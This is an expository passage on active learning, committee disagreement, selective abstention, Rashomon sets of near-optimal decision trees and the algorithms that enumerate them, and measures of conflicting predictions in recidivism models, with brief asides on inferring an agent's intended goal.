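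It is also hard to prove that queries will be informative. Freund and colleagues proved a minimum of 0.672 bits per query, in any number of dimensions, for a class of linear rules in which each input includes its own cut-off. Their minimum for perceptrons is much weaker. It requires an initial phase of random examples to confine the weights to a cone, and even with uniform distributions it is 0.672 × α^(5d), where d is the number of weights and α is below 1 but closer to 1 for a narrower cone. With 100 weights and α = 0.99, that is only 0.004 bits. The error is still proven to fall exponentially, but the guaranteed rate is far slower than the rate in the simulation.

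A learner could also construct its own queries instead of waiting for suitable inputs. Freund and colleagues describe an attempt by Baum and Lang to train a network on handwritten characters in this way. Many of the images their algorithm generated contained no recognisable character, so people could not label them.

Screening real inputs avoids meaningless queries, but it can find only the disagreements that occur among those inputs. If the inputs are all levels with the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that pursues the coin and one that goes right never disagree. The algorithm soon stops, and its guarantee covers only such levels.

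### Asking wherever any two hypotheses disagree

A more cautious rule is to request a label whenever any two members of the version space disagree, even if nearly all of them agree. These inputs form the region of disagreement. The learner can deduce the label of every other input, so it ends up with the same version space as if it had requested all the labels. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, analysed this rule for data without noise. Their neural-network version approximated the specific and general boundaries of the version space and generalised significantly better in three test domains.

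The rule saves many labels only if the region of disagreement shrinks as the surviving hypotheses improve. In 2007, Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this, the disagreement coefficient θ. For any level of error r, take all hypotheses whose true error is at most r and find the probability that a random input is one on which some of them disagree. Then

θ = the largest value of (probability of disagreement) ÷ r,

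where r ranges from the target error upwards.

In the threshold game, the hypotheses with error at most r are the thresholds within r of the true one. They disagree only on numbers in that range, which has length 2r, so θ is 2. When θ is this low, the learner can ignore most inputs once its hypotheses are good.

When every surviving hypothesis has an error of at most r, at most a share θr of new inputs will require a label. By the usual theory, reducing the errors to r/2 takes a number of inputs roughly proportional to d/r. The product is about θd labels for each halving of the error, regardless of r. Reaching an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is roughly proportional to

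θ d log(1/ε),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors.

In some problems θ is so large that this bound offers no saving. Suppose one rule rejects every input, and each of 1,000 others accepts a different 0.1% of inputs. If the first rule is correct, each of the others has an error of 0.1%, but together they disagree with it on every input, so θ is 1,000. As in Goldman and Kearns's class of rules with single exceptions, confirming the first rule takes a separate label to rule out each of the others, 1,000 in all.

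Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in 2005 that this problem arises even for straight lines in a plane. His inputs lie on a circle. If the true rule puts the whole circle on one side of the line, the alternatives include lines that cut off one small arc. To rule these out, the learner must check about 1/ε separate arcs of probability ε, however it chooses its queries. If the true line cuts off a large arc, the learner can find a point inside it with a few random labels and then locate both ends by bisection. The benefit of choosing queries can thus depend on which rule in the class is true.

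### When labels are noisy or the class is wrong

When labels are noisy, one contradictory label isn't enough to rule out a hypothesis. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, adapted Cohn and colleagues' rule to noisy labels. For each new input, their algorithm fits one hypothesis that must accept the input and another that must reject it. If one makes clearly more errors on the earlier data, the algorithm infers the label from the other. If the difference is too small to be reliable, it requests the label. They proved that the method never needs more labels than the standard bound for learning from random examples.

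Noise reduces the saving in labels. Let ν be the error of the best hypothesis in the class, and let ε now be the acceptable error above ν. The bound on the number of labels is multiplied by about 1 + ν²/ε². If the best hypothesis is wrong on 10% of cases, this factor is 101 for an ε of 1% and about 10,000 for an ε of 0.1%. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that a term of order ν²/ε² is unavoidable for any active learner. The error can therefore fall exponentially with the number of labels until the excess is about as large as ν. After that, halving the excess takes about four times as many labels.

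Queries can even do harm when the learner and the true rule belong to different classes. In *Learning from queries for maximum information gain in imperfectly learnable problems*, Sollich and Saad calculated how queries affect a linear model that learns from a perceptron. The linear model can only approximate the perceptron's rule, because it outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, whereas the perceptron outputs only the sign of such a sum, +1 or −1.

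Queries that roughly halved the set of perceptrons consistent with the data identified the perceptron exponentially fast, but the linear model had a larger error when trained on them than on random inputs. Even with unlimited data from these queries, it generally did not reach its lowest possible error. The queries clustered closer and closer to the boundary where the perceptron's output jumps from −1 to +1, so the linear model learned too steep a slope. Queries that reduced uncertainty about the linear model's own weights did better than random inputs, but their relative advantage disappeared as the data grew.

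Even with a suitable class, some disagreements are not worth resolving. In *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, Roy and McCallum point out that query by committee can select outliers and can use labels to eliminate hypotheses without affecting the error rate. Their method instead retrains the model with each possible query and each label it might receive, then estimates the resulting error on a sample of unlabelled cases. In a document-classification experiment, it reached 85% of full performance with a quarter of the examples that a version of query by committee needed. The method is feasible only for models that are quick to retrain, such as the simple word-count classifier in the experiments.

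### Abstaining unless all consistent hypotheses agree

Disagreement can also determine when a trained model should give no answer. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed a learner that classifies a case only if every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label, and abstains otherwise. If the training labels are correct and the true rule is in the hypothesis class, this learner never misclassifies a case, because the true rule is one of the hypotheses that agree.

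In the threshold game, it abstains on an average of 17% of new numbers after ten random examples.

Guaranteeing few abstentions takes more data than guaranteeing few errors. In the example of Aldo's water sport there are 96 possible days, so the region of disagreement is one of at most 2⁹⁶ sets of days. It contains no training examples, because all members of the version space agree on the training examples. If a particular set has a probability above 10%, the chance that m random examples all miss it is below e^(−m/10). Summed over all 2⁹⁶ sets, the chance that the region of disagreement has a probability above 10% is at most 2⁹⁶ × e^(−m/10), which is below 5% when m is at least 696. By comparison, 99 examples were enough for any one consistent hypothesis to have an error of at most 10%.

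Some infinite classes allow no such guarantee without assumptions about the distribution of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that with linear classifiers, some distributions make the learner abstain on almost every input, however large the sample. They also proved that under a mixture of Gaussians, the share of abstentions falls quickly as the sample grows.

### Mistakes that the whole committee shares

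If the true rule is outside the class, all the hypotheses can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the true rule in the three-feature example accepts any object with at least two features. This rule fits the first two labels, but no conjunction expresses it. The learner queries the yellow, round object and gets a positive label. It then queries the object that is only yellow and the object that is only round, and both labels are negative. The only remaining conjunction is "yellow and round", so the disagreement ends and the learner stops. This conjunction fits every label the learner has seen, but it misclassifies two of the eight kinds of object, namely those that are far right and either yellow or round, but not both.

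More queries chosen by disagreement would not reveal the mistake, because the committee no longer disagrees about any input. Labelling random inputs could reveal it. If all eight kinds of object are equally common, each random label has a one-in-four chance of exposing the error, and ten have a 94% chance of exposing it at least once. A cautious learner would therefore request some labels for inputs on which the committee agrees.

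A practical committee may be biased even when the class contains the true rule. The theory requires random draws from the version space, but people usually build a committee by training the same kind of model several times, on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. If the training procedure favours one kind of solution, the members can agree on it even though other solutions fit the data equally well. Ten agents trained on the original coin levels might all go right when the coin moves, and their agreement would not be evidence that going right was the intended goal.

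For small model classes, researchers can now list every near-optimal model instead of sampling. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) built the committee from every near-optimal sparse decision tree. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions about its features, and a sparse tree uses few questions. Because many trees make identical predictions, they kept one tree from each group that agreed on all the unlabelled cases.

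The researchers compared this committee with a random forest, whose trees each use a random part of the data and features and so may fit poorly. The enumerated committee led to better predictions on five datasets, with an improvement of up to 20% on an artificial logic problem. Keeping the duplicate trees sometimes worked slightly better, possibly because it gave more weight to complex patterns. The computation was slow, averaging about eight and a half hours per run with only 200 records from a dataset on reoffending. The researchers also claim faster theoretical convergence in the abstract, but leave the proof to future work.

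In *REALITrees*, Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 20 datasets, with 25 runs on each. They scored each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and formed the committee from all trees scoring within a chosen percentage of the best. After each new label, the program listed all such trees again and requested a label for the case that split their votes most evenly.

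On the median dataset, this method needed less than half as many labels as random selection to achieve 70%, 80% or 90% of the possible gain in accuracy. Random-forest committees were less reliable and sometimes needed more than twice as many labels as random selection. The method's median running time was about 80 minutes, compared with about eight for the forests, but the extra time may be reasonable when an expert has to supply each label.

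One version of the method gave better-fitting trees more votes, but the weights were nearly equal in practice. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, the committee had 82,063 trees, and its effective size after weighting was 82,052. Weighting by fit also doesn't remove duplicates, because trees with identical predictions and the same number of leaves get equal weight. The gains on such datasets therefore probably come more from the choice of committee members than from the weighting.

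The researchers also used artificial data to test the effect of wrong labels. Wrong labels enlarge the Rashomon set, and a moderate number of them increased the enumerated committee's advantage over the forests. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the committee's accuracy levelled off nearly 100 queries earlier than the forests' did. At 45%, when the labels were little better than random, the advantage disappeared.

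In another test, the true rule was a linear threshold over 20 features. Trees are poorly suited to such a rule because they split the data on one feature at a time. The best sparse tree for the full dataset was right on 84.6% of cases, compared with 98.4% for a linear model. Every committee of trees did worse than random selection, though the enumerated committee did better than the forests. The enumerated committee includes every near-optimal tree, but all of them share the limitations of trees.

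A suitable class was not always enough either. In a further test, the label depended on whether the sum of three yes/no features was even, which a tree with three levels of questions can express exactly. There were only 100 examples and up to 26 irrelevant features. At first, all the tree committees did worse than random selection, and the enumerated ones also did worse than the forests, because chance patterns in the few labelled cases dominated the near-optimal trees. With many irrelevant features, the enumerated committees overtook the forests only after acquiring more labels.

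## Exhaustive enumeration of near-optimal models in small model classes

To build a committee from every near-optimal decision tree, a program first has to find those trees. This is possible in principle because trees that ask yes/no questions about a fixed set of features are finite in number. In practice there are far too many to check one at a time. A tree of depth at most d is either a single leaf or a first split on one of p features, followed by a smaller tree on each side that uses the other p − 1 features. The number of trees is therefore

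T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)², with T(0, p) = 1.

For depth 4, this gives 5.6 × 10¹³ trees with 10 features and 8.4 × 10¹⁸ with 20.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives more than 9.3 × 10²⁰ trees for depth 4 and 10 features, while *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for depth 4 and 20 features. Both cite the same 2019 paper, but their counts conflict because adding features cannot reduce the number of trees. The formula supports the second figure. Counting both possible labels for every leaf does not explain the first, since it raises the total for 10 features only to 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

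### How TreeFARMS lists every good tree

Xin and colleagues' algorithm, TreeFARMS, was the first to list the whole Rashomon set of sparse decision trees on real datasets. It gives each tree t the score

Obj(t) = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves),

where λ is a penalty per leaf and lower scores are better. With 1,000 training cases and λ = 0.01, a leaf costs as much as ten errors, so an extra split improves the score only if it corrects more than ten cases.

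TreeFARMS first runs an existing program, GOSDT, to find the best possible score, Obj*. It then sets the threshold for membership at

θ = (1 + ε) × Obj*.

The tolerance ε here is a proportion of the best score rather than a fixed amount. If the best score is 0.20 and ε is 10%, the threshold is 0.22.

The search grows trees from the top down. A partial tree has some finished leaves and some that the search may still split. Further splits cannot reduce the errors in the finished leaves and can only add to the number of leaves, so those errors plus the penalty for all current leaves are a lower bound on the score of every tree that could grow from the partial one. If the bound exceeds θ, TreeFARMS discards those trees without evaluating them.

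Two cases with the same features always reach the same leaf, so if their labels differ, any tree gets at least one of them wrong. TreeFARMS adds these unavoidable errors in the unfinished leaves to the bound, which makes it tighter.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training cases, the penalty λ is 0.01 per leaf, and the best tree has 170 errors and three leaves. Its score is 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20, and with a 10% tolerance the threshold is 0.22. The program reaches a partial tree with four leaves, and the two finished leaves misclassify 165 cases. The basic bound is 0.165 + 0.04 = 0.205, so the tree could still lead to a member of the set. But the unfinished leaves contain identical cases with conflicting labels, which force at least 20 more errors. The bound rises to 0.225, above the threshold, so the program discards the whole branch.

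If the conflicting labels forced only eight errors, the bound would be 0.213 and the program would keep the partial tree. One more split would add a leaf and raise the bound to 0.223, so the program would consider this tree but not extend it.

A search for the single best tree can discard much more. Once it has found a tree that scores 0.20, it can drop this branch at the first step, when the bound is 0.205. TreeFARMS has to keep every branch that might contain a tree scoring 0.22 or less.

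Storing the results is also difficult, because a Rashomon set can contain more trees than a computer can store individually. Many of these trees share subtrees, and many subtrees have the same score because it is calculated from whole-number counts of errors and leaves. For each part of the data that a branch can reach, TreeFARMS stores one record for all subtrees with the same score, and larger trees refer to these records.

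Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten cases, a first split that divides them in half, and a threshold of 0.40. Three records describe the left half and two describe the right. Each combination of a left and a right record gives the following trees:

| | Right: one leaf scoring 0.20 | Right: two subtrees scoring 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Left: one leaf scoring 0.30 | 0.50, over the threshold | 2 trees at 0.40 |
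| Left: two subtrees scoring 0.20 | 2 trees at 0.40 | 4 trees at 0.30 |
| Left: two subtrees scoring 0.10 | 2 trees at 0.30 | 4 trees at 0.20 |

The set contains 14 trees with only three different scores, so three new records can describe them all. The reduction in storage grows quickly with size, since a record of 1,000 subtrees on the left and another of 1,000 on the right together represent a million trees. The records also hold counts, which let the program draw trees uniformly at random from a set too large to write out.

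### How many trees there are, and how few of them retraining finds

One of the test datasets, COMPAS, contains 6,907 records of people released from custody, described by 12 yes/no features such as "younger than 23" or "more than three prior offences". The trees predict who will be arrested again within two years. With λ = 0.01 and a 10% tolerance, TreeFARMS found about 265,000 trees in three seconds. With λ = 0.005 and a 15% tolerance, there were 10¹² trees, nearly four million times as many. The size of a Rashomon set thus depends heavily on settings the analyst chooses.

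The number of near-optimal trees also depends on the data. For a dataset of votes in the US Congress, only one tree was within 15% of the best score, while for a survey on restaurant coupons, roughly 440 million trees were within 10%.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary retraining could find the same trees, giving several methods about as much time as TreeFARMS had needed. One method trained random forests, which build trees greedily. Another drew random samples three-quarters the size of the dataset and found the best possible tree for each. The table gives approximate numbers of near-optimal trees, calculated from the published rates per second.

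| Dataset | Time | Whole set | Found by random forests | Found as best trees for random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 17 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan defaults | 64 minutes | 81,000 | 12,400 | under 20 |
| COMPAS | 3 seconds | 265,000 | 210 | 6 |
| Artificial logic problem | 46 seconds | 106 million | 0 | 14 |
| Restaurant coupons | 5 minutes | 440 million | 7,800 | 18 |

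Random forests found less than 0.1% of the set on COMPAS but about 15% on the loan data, an exception to the paper's conclusion that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver". Finding the best tree for each sample worked poorly because many samples gave the same tree, and others gave trees that scored too badly on the full data to belong to the set. Xin and colleagues point out that they could measure how much these methods missed only because they had the complete list.

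They also proved a relationship in the other direction. If K of the n training cases are removed, the best tree for the remaining cases is still in the original Rashomon set, provided that

ε ≥ 2K / (n × Obj*).

With a best score of 0.20 and 1% of the cases removed, the condition is ε ≥ 10%. A set with a 10% tolerance therefore includes every tree that would be the best after removing some 1% of the data. But the trees in the set are not guaranteed to be the best for some smaller sample, and the experiments suggest that few are.

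This matters for any attempt to list an agent's possible goals by training it many times. The runs are evidence of which goals that procedure tends to produce, but they can miss most of the goals that fit.

The comparison is limited because the table counts trees separately even if they make identical predictions. Retraining could therefore miss 99.9% of the trees but a much smaller share of the distinct ways to classify cases. Agents also usually use neural networks, whose near-optimal solutions researchers can only sample.

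### A faster but incomplete list

The time and memory TreeFARMS needs can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. Heile and colleagues ran it on 24 datasets, most of them large, with limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory, and it finished on only four.

PRAXIS is much faster than TreeFARMS but may miss some good trees. For every possible split, a quick routine called the proxy builds one complete subtree for each side. PRAXIS explores the split only if the scores of these two subtrees add up to no more than the threshold. It can therefore discard a split that leads to good trees because the proxy didn't find one, whereas TreeFARMS discards a branch only if it can prove that no good tree lies there.

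Suppose the threshold is 0.22 and the proxy's subtrees score 0.13 on the left and 0.10 on the right. The total is 0.23, so PRAXIS drops the split. If a subtree scoring 0.08 existed on the right, PRAXIS would miss a tree scoring 0.21, but it never spends time on a branch that yields no tree within the threshold.

The default proxy tries each possible split, completes both sides greedily, and chooses the split with the best total. It then repeats the process within each side. A purely greedy method would choose each split without checking how well the tree could continue below it.

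After accepting a split, PRAXIS searches the left side within the part of the threshold that remains after accounting for the proxy's right-hand subtree. If it finds a better left-hand subtree than the proxy's, it can raise the limit for the right side, and vice versa. PRAXIS alternates between the sides until neither limit rises, which recovers some trees it would otherwise miss.

Heile and colleagues proved that the running time with the default proxy is at most proportional to

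|R| × n × k³ × d³,

where |R| is the number of trees in the Rashomon set, n the number of training cases, k the number of features and d the depth limit. For each tree in the set, doubling the number of features thus multiplies the bound by eight. The exact algorithms can need exponential time per tree in the worst case.

On a customer churn dataset with 472 features, PRAXIS finished in 35 seconds, while SORTeD, a newer exact algorithm, took more than 34 hours. On a version of COMPAS with 44 features, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds and TreeFARMS took 65 seconds.

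PRAXIS recovered, on average, at least 98.4% of the true set on every one of 22 datasets, each tested with two leaf penalties. On most datasets it recovered the whole set. Any tree it returns is easy to verify by computing its score, but missing trees are harder to detect because counting them requires an exact list of the true set.

Heile and colleagues also repeated the resampling comparison with the proxy alone, running it on random resamples of the data for as long as PRAXIS had run. On the four large datasets for which they show results, this found none or only a small fraction of the trees in the estimated Rashomon set. The proxy builds much better trees than a greedy method does, so the poor coverage in the earlier experiment was probably not just a weakness of random forests.

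### Continuous features and continuous models

All these algorithms require binary features, so an analyst has to convert a numeric feature such as age into yes/no questions in advance. The 12 COMPAS features allow cut-offs at ages 21, 23, 26 and 46, so a tree that splits at age 30 is outside the class, however well it fits the data.

*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first exact algorithm that uses the order of continuous values instead of treating every cut-off as a separate feature. Neighbouring cut-offs send most cases down the same branch. If two cut-offs send m cases down different branches, the best trees that use them differ by at most m errors.

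ArborEnum uses this fact to skip cut-offs. A tree's score is its number of errors plus a fixed number for each leaf. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 75 and the tree completed from one cut-off scores 85. A tree that uses a cut-off eight cases away cannot score below 77, so the program skips that cut-off. With a cut-off 12 cases away, the score could be as low as 73, so the program has to check it.

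The guarantee holds when ArborEnum finds the best completion for each cut-off it evaluates. Approximate versions use a quick proxy instead, and they achieved a median speedup of 270-fold while recovering almost all the trees. The experiments also showed that a coarse set of cut-offs can miss many good trees, important features and cases on which good trees disagree. An enumeration is exhaustive only for the class of models the analyst chose. A list of an agent's possible goals would have the same limitation, because it could include only goals that the list's vocabulary can express.

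Nobody can list all the models in a class with continuous coefficients, because there are infinitely many. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues study models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. They approximate the Rashomon set with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it in coefficient space. If a user's edit produces a model outside the ellipsoid, the program finds the closest model inside.

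### What the Rashomon ratio measures

The Rashomon ratio is meant to measure how common good trees are in the whole model class, which a count of the trees in a Rashomon set does not show. Secondary sources report ratios both above 10% and near 10⁻³⁷%.

The second figure comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr's *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, the 2022 version of their study of Rashomon curves. They estimated the ratio for trees of depth seven on 38 datasets, with a fixed tolerance of five percentage points of error. They describe ratios of around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸% as large and ratios of 10⁻⁴⁰% or less as small. None of the measured ratios exceeds 10%.

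This number is so small mostly because its denominator includes every possible labelling of a tree's leaves, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that good models are common. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, which can be labelled positive or negative in 2¹²⁸ ways. The researchers sampled 250,000 trees at a time and labelled each tree's leaves according to the training data. The largest ratio they show, 2.9387 × 10⁻³⁷% for a credit card dataset, equals 1/2¹²⁸ to every digit given. This suggests that every tree they sampled for that dataset was near-optimal, and that the estimate counted one good labelling out of 2¹²⁸ for each set of splits.

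By the same calculation, 75%, 59% and 47% of the sampled trees were near-optimal on the paper's other three examples of datasets with large ratios. On one example with a small ratio, the figure was 0.03%. Good trees can therefore be very common or almost non-existent in the same dataset, depending on whether one counts trees whose labels are assigned without using the data.

The ratio also depends on the size of the class. In the 2019 version of the study, Semenova and colleagues increased the depth of trees, or the degree of polynomials, step by step on 52 datasets. In all 52, the best model at first improved while the ratio grew or stayed about the same. Then the best loss hardly changed and the ratio fell, because the class kept growing without gaining better models.

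Researchers have mainly used the ratio to argue that an accurate simple model probably exists, without first searching for one. One theorem in the 2022 paper treats a simple class as a random sample from a more complex one. If a share r of the complex class is near-optimal, the chance that none of N simple models is near-optimal is about (1 − r)^N. With 100,000 simple models and a ratio of 0.0053%, that chance is 0.5%.

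At a ratio of 10⁻³⁷%, the same reasoning gives no assurance, since the expected number of near-optimal models among 100,000 random ones would be about 10⁻³⁴. But the leaves of real simple trees are labelled according to the data, so these trees are not random draws from all possible labellings. If only trees labelled this way are counted, the ratios on these datasets are far above the required level.

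A second theorem does not rely on random sampling. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, and that the loss changes smoothly between similar models. If the Rashomon set contains B complex models that are all more than 2δ apart, each has a different simple neighbour, so at least B simple models perform about as well. This bound depends on how widely the good models are spread, not on their share of the class.

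The experiments support a weaker practical test. Whenever the ratio was large, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, had training accuracies within about five percentage points of each other. However, the algorithms also performed alike on some datasets with very small ratios, so similar performance across methods suggests that the Rashomon set is large but does not prove it.

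### Whether noise enlarges the set

Rashomon ratios are often large for data on criminal justice, healthcare and lending, where outcomes are hard to predict. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise leading analysts to switch to a simpler model class. The ratio can rise after the switch because the class is smaller, even if the number of good models does not increase.

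Noise can also act directly. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of cases and another on 15%, and then 10% of all labels are flipped at random. A model with error e is now wrong on a share

0.9e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.1 + 0.8e

of cases, so the two error rates become 18% and 22%. The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to four. With a fixed tolerance of four points, the second model was outside the Rashomon set before the labels were flipped and is inside it afterwards.

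Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved that flipping labels at random never removes a model from the Rashomon set defined by expected error on the whole population. It may not add any models if none lie just outside the tolerance.

Noise in the features has a less regular effect. The same researchers studied cases drawn from two bell curves, one for each label, and classifiers that place a single cut-off between them. Their numerical calculations show that the Rashomon set is smallest when the centres of the curves are about two standard deviations apart. The set grows if the curves move closer together, because all cut-offs become similarly poor, or further apart, because many cut-offs in the gap work well.

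Noise is therefore only one cause of large Rashomon sets. In the 2022 paper's examples, the algorithms were highly accurate on two of the four datasets with the largest ratios. Rudin and colleagues add that it is easy to construct data with an extremely small Rashomon set, although most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones.

The 2023 paper also introduces pattern diversity, the average difference in predictions between distinct classification patterns in the Rashomon set, and gives reasons why it tends to rise with label noise.

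### The range of a feature's importance

With a complete list, researchers can check whether a feature matters to every good model or only to the one an algorithm happened to return. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici introduced a measure for this, called model class reliance, in 2019.

It builds on the scrambling test from the earlier comparison of loan models, which exchanges one feature's values between cases. For trees, Xin and colleagues define

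model reliance = (error after scrambling + λ × leaves) ÷ (original error + λ × leaves).

With λ = 0.01, a tree with three leaves and an error of 20% has a score of 0.23. If scrambling a feature raises the error to 30%, the score becomes 0.33 and the tree's reliance on that feature is 1.43. A tree that doesn't use the feature has a reliance of exactly 1.

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature across the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on the feature. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model relies on it much. A wide range that starts near 1 means some good models rely on the feature and others use it little or not at all.

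Finding both ends of this range was impractical for complicated classes before there was a list of all the good trees. With the list, the program calculates each tree's reliance on a feature and takes the minimum and maximum. In a survey about coupons for bars, two features describing how often people went to bars were the most important for all the good trees. On COMPAS, features based on the number of prior offences were very important to some good trees. A random sample of a quarter of the trees was usually enough to estimate the ranges well.

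In the earlier example, the features "yellow", "round" and "far right" always occurred together in training, so a model could fit all the labels using any one of them alone. The range for every feature therefore starts at 1, and none of them is essential. Examining only one trained model would show a strong reliance on whichever feature it had learned to use.

The range describes prediction within one class of models. It doesn't show which features cause the outcome, and Xin and colleagues warn against interpreting their trees causally. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* (Donnelly, 2026) uses the variation across many good models to set bounds on which variables could plausibly drive an outcome, even when some relevant variables are missing from the data.

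### Choosing a model from the set

Rudin and colleagues regard a large Rashomon set as an opportunity. Experts often cannot state all their requirements in advance, but they can recognise a flaw when they see a model. Under the usual approach, each objection requires formulating and solving a new optimisation problem. Given a list of the near-optimal models, a program can instead pick out those that also satisfy a fairness rule, or those in which a higher value of some feature never lowers the predicted risk. The interactive tool TimberTrek lets people browse such a list of 1,365 good trees for COMPAS.

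In the loan data, this choice includes simple models that are almost as accurate as complex ones. A single tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, close to boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network. Donnelly describes a similar use for image classifiers, in which people look through many accurate models to find one that doesn't base its predictions on a spurious reason.

The list can also be used with a performance measure other than the one used to produce it. When one label is much more common than the other, accuracy can be misleading, and balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, is often better. Xin and colleagues proved that a Rashomon set based on accuracy contains every tree with good balanced accuracy if the set's threshold is high enough. In one of their examples, the tree that scored best on accuracy was a single leaf that gave every case the same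 label, while the tree that scored best on balanced accuracy had six leaves.

The training data cannot narrow the choice any further. Vidal and Ferry (2026) say in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that the central question becomes which accurate model to choose, and that accuracy alone cannot justify the answer. A fairness rule, a preference for simplicity or an expert's knowledge can settle the choice, but each comes from outside the data. Two institutions with the same data but different criteria may choose different trees and so reach different decisions about some people.

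The earlier guarantees for near-optimal models hold only if new cases come from the training distribution. Rudin and colleagues argue for choosing carefully among these models because this condition often fails in practice. When it fails, a selection criterion helps only if it reflects how the models will behave in the new conditions.

Selection also requires that the listed models be ready to use. TreeFARMS outputs complete trees, so an analyst can deploy whichever one they prefer. A list of goals that fit an agent's training reward would be less useful, because a developer who recognised "get the coin" as the intended goal would still have to find a way to train an agent that pursues it.

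## Measurements of conflicting predictions in decisions about people

When a court or lender uses a model, the choice between two near-optimal models can change the outcome for a particular person. Researchers measure this effect by counting the people whose predictions depend on the choice. Marx and colleagues introduced the two standard measures, ambiguity and discrepancy, in a 2020 paper. Both start from a baseline model, h₀, the one the institution would normally deploy.

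### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one model in the Rashomon set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the institution replaced h₀ with a single model from the set. For n people, with 1[…] equal to 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

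discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

where h ranges over the Rashomon set and xᵢ is the data on person i. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Ambiguity can use a different model for each person, while discrepancy has to use one model for everybody, so discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity.

The earlier example of the square, with 25 points at each corner, shows how far apart the two can be. The four best linear classifiers make these predictions:

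| Corner | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each classifier misclassifies the 25 points at one corner. If A is the baseline, switching to B, C or D changes the predictions at (1, 1) and at one other corner, so the discrepancy is 50%. That other corner is different for B, C and D, so every point's prediction changes under at least one of them, and the ambiguity is 100%.

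The baseline's error rate sets a limit on discrepancy. When two models give a person opposite yes/no predictions, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of conflicts therefore cannot exceed the two models' errors added together. If the baseline has error rate L(h₀), any model in the Rashomon set has an error rate of at most L(h₀) + ε, so

discrepancy ≤ 2L(h₀) + ε.

In the square, the limit is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, which equals the discrepancy. Two models reach the limit only if they never misclassify the same case, because each shared error reduces the number of conflicts by two. Ambiguity can exceed this limit, as it does in the square, because different models can conflict with the baseline about different people.

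A more accurate baseline leaves less room for discrepancy, but Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) explain in *Model Multiplicity* why conflict can still increase as models improve. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which are also more sensitive to random choices in training. Models have to converge on the same predictions only as they approach the lowest error that any model could achieve, and most real models are far from that point.

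### Finding the most conflicting model

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues calculated both measures with mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. To find the discrepancy, they gave each training case a variable that equals 1 if the new model agrees with the baseline and 0 otherwise. A solver then looks for the weights that minimise the sum of these variables while keeping the error rate within ε of the baseline's.

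Like the tree searches, the solver discards branches that cannot contain a better model. The answer is exact if the solver finishes. If it runs out of time, the best model found gives a lower limit on the discrepancy, and the solver's bound on the unexplored branches gives an upper limit.

Computing ambiguity requires solving a separate optimization problem for each person. The solver searches for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses that person's prediction. If that classifier's error rate is within the tolerance, the person counts towards the ambiguity.

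Training a sample of models is easier, but for a given baseline it gives only a lower bound on the amount of conflict, because the missing models could only add conflicts.

### Two studies of recidivism

The main experiment in the 2020 paper used a version of the COMPAS data with 5,380 people and 18 features, and the models predicted rearrest for any crime. The best linear classifier was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases. Another classifier, less than one percentage point worse, gave about 17% of people a different prediction. 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one classifier within one percentage point of the best.

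The measured discrepancy of 17% was far below the theoretical limit of 66%. The published error rates imply that the baseline and the most conflicting model made most of their errors on the same people, who were about a quarter of the total.

The researchers also tried the simpler method of training 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties and counting the conflicts among the near-optimal ones. This gave a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. A developer who relied on this sample would have missed more than three quarters of the people whose predictions depended on the choice of model.

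Across eight datasets on recidivism and pretrial release in the United States, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% at the same tolerance. In predictions of violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

Developers would not necessarily train the most conflicting of these models, because the solver found them by searching for conflict.

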